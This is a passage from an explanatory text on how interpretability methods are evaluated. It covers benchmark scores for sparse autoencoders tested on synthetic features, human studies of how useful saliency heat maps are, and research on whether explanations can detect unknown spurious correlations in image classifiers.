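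Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin used artificial data made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on the data and measured how closely their features matched the known ones. The table gives the rank correlation between this match and each benchmark score. A good benchmark should have a high positive correlation.

| Benchmark | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
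|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (uses 1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (removes 10, 100 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (removes 10, 100 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse-probing row covers tasks that combine features the autoencoder had room to learn with features it had no room to learn. At the largest setting, SCR tended to give better autoencoders lower scores. Even at the smallest setting, which is the usual one, it ranked a perfect autoencoder built from the known features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP correlated more strongly with quality when the test used features the autoencoders had no room to learn, which suggests it was measuring something else. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 features, so selecting by either score would have favored an untrained autoencoder.

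Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, from different random starting points. On several measures, a different design scored best in each round of training. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. The best of the other three came from a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks instead of the original five.

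Reconstruction error separated autoencoders most clearly and consistently. This makes it convenient for comparing designs, but it can still be the wrong thing to measure. The trend towards better reconstruction brought no significant gain in probing, which fits the Google DeepMind interpretability team's doubts about reconstruction error. Chanin also says the same team reported in 2025 that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on a safety-related probing task.

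Sparse probing is also limited, because a high score may show that the network's activity contains the information being tested for without showing that the autoencoder has found the right features. On the artificial data, almost every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy at recognizing single features using 16 of its own, although their match to the known features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing and two other tests.

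### Faithfulness scores and human understanding

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested 1,150 people on whether explanations helped them predict an image classifier's answers. The explanations were heat maps marking the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Researchers usually score such maps for faithfulness by deleting the marked parts and measuring how much the network's confidence falls.

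Participants first saw images with the network's answers and heat maps, then predicted its answers to new images without any maps. Other participants trained without maps. If $h$ is the prediction of a person who trained with maps and $h_0$ that of a person who trained without, the usefulness of a method is

$$\text{usefulness}=\frac{\Pr[h(x)=f(x)]}{\Pr[h_0(x)=f(x)]}$$

The result combines three rounds of training, and a value above 1 means the maps helped. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image but contained no information about the network.

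| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than the animal. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. In the second task, the network classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and all six methods helped a little. In the third, the network had misclassified half of the photographs, and no method helped. Grad-CAM had the best score in the first task and the worst in the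 third.

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they tested predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell what the marked area represented, predicted failures better. With six methods and three tasks, there were only 18 results to predict, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, the table shows that no single ranking of methods holds for every task.

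Results probably differ between tasks because a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output, but not which features the network detected there. People can apply a rule such as "the network relies on the snow" to the next picture. If the map highlights a dog's head in a misclassified photograph, people still don't know what the network mistook it for. Colin and colleagues also point out that a complete list of a network's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but wouldn't help anyone.

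### Finding a flaw that nobody suspects

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines a harder case than the husky and wolf study, whose participants could see the snow in the pictures. Here, an engineer receives a flawed network, doesn't know what the flaw is and may have no examples that contain it. The paper's motivating example is a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image.

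They created such flaws deliberately by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class $j$. To confirm that a network relied on the added signal, they measured

$$\Pr\big[f(x\text{ with the signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\ne j\big]$$

which is how often adding the signal changes another answer to $j$. They counted a network as flawed if this was above 0.85 for a signal, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared explanations of the flawed and normal networks.

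Heat maps could reveal a tag or stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and used images that contained the signal, but they worked less well for the blurred background. With ordinary images, none of the methods reliably distinguished flawed networks from normal ones. Some heat maps also highlighted a signal in networks that did not rely on it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound network.

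A surrogate fitted and scored on X-rays without tags would have the same difficulty.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No type of explanation helped participants detect the flaw when they had not been told about possible false signals. When they did know about the signals, there was evidence of a benefit only for visible signals, and only from a method that tests whether the network relies on a concept the user has named. The more optimistic *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals, and it proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

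An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can run a simpler test by pasting it onto other X-rays and checking whether the network's answers change. This test needs neither an explanation nor a surrogate, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to establish which networks were flawed.
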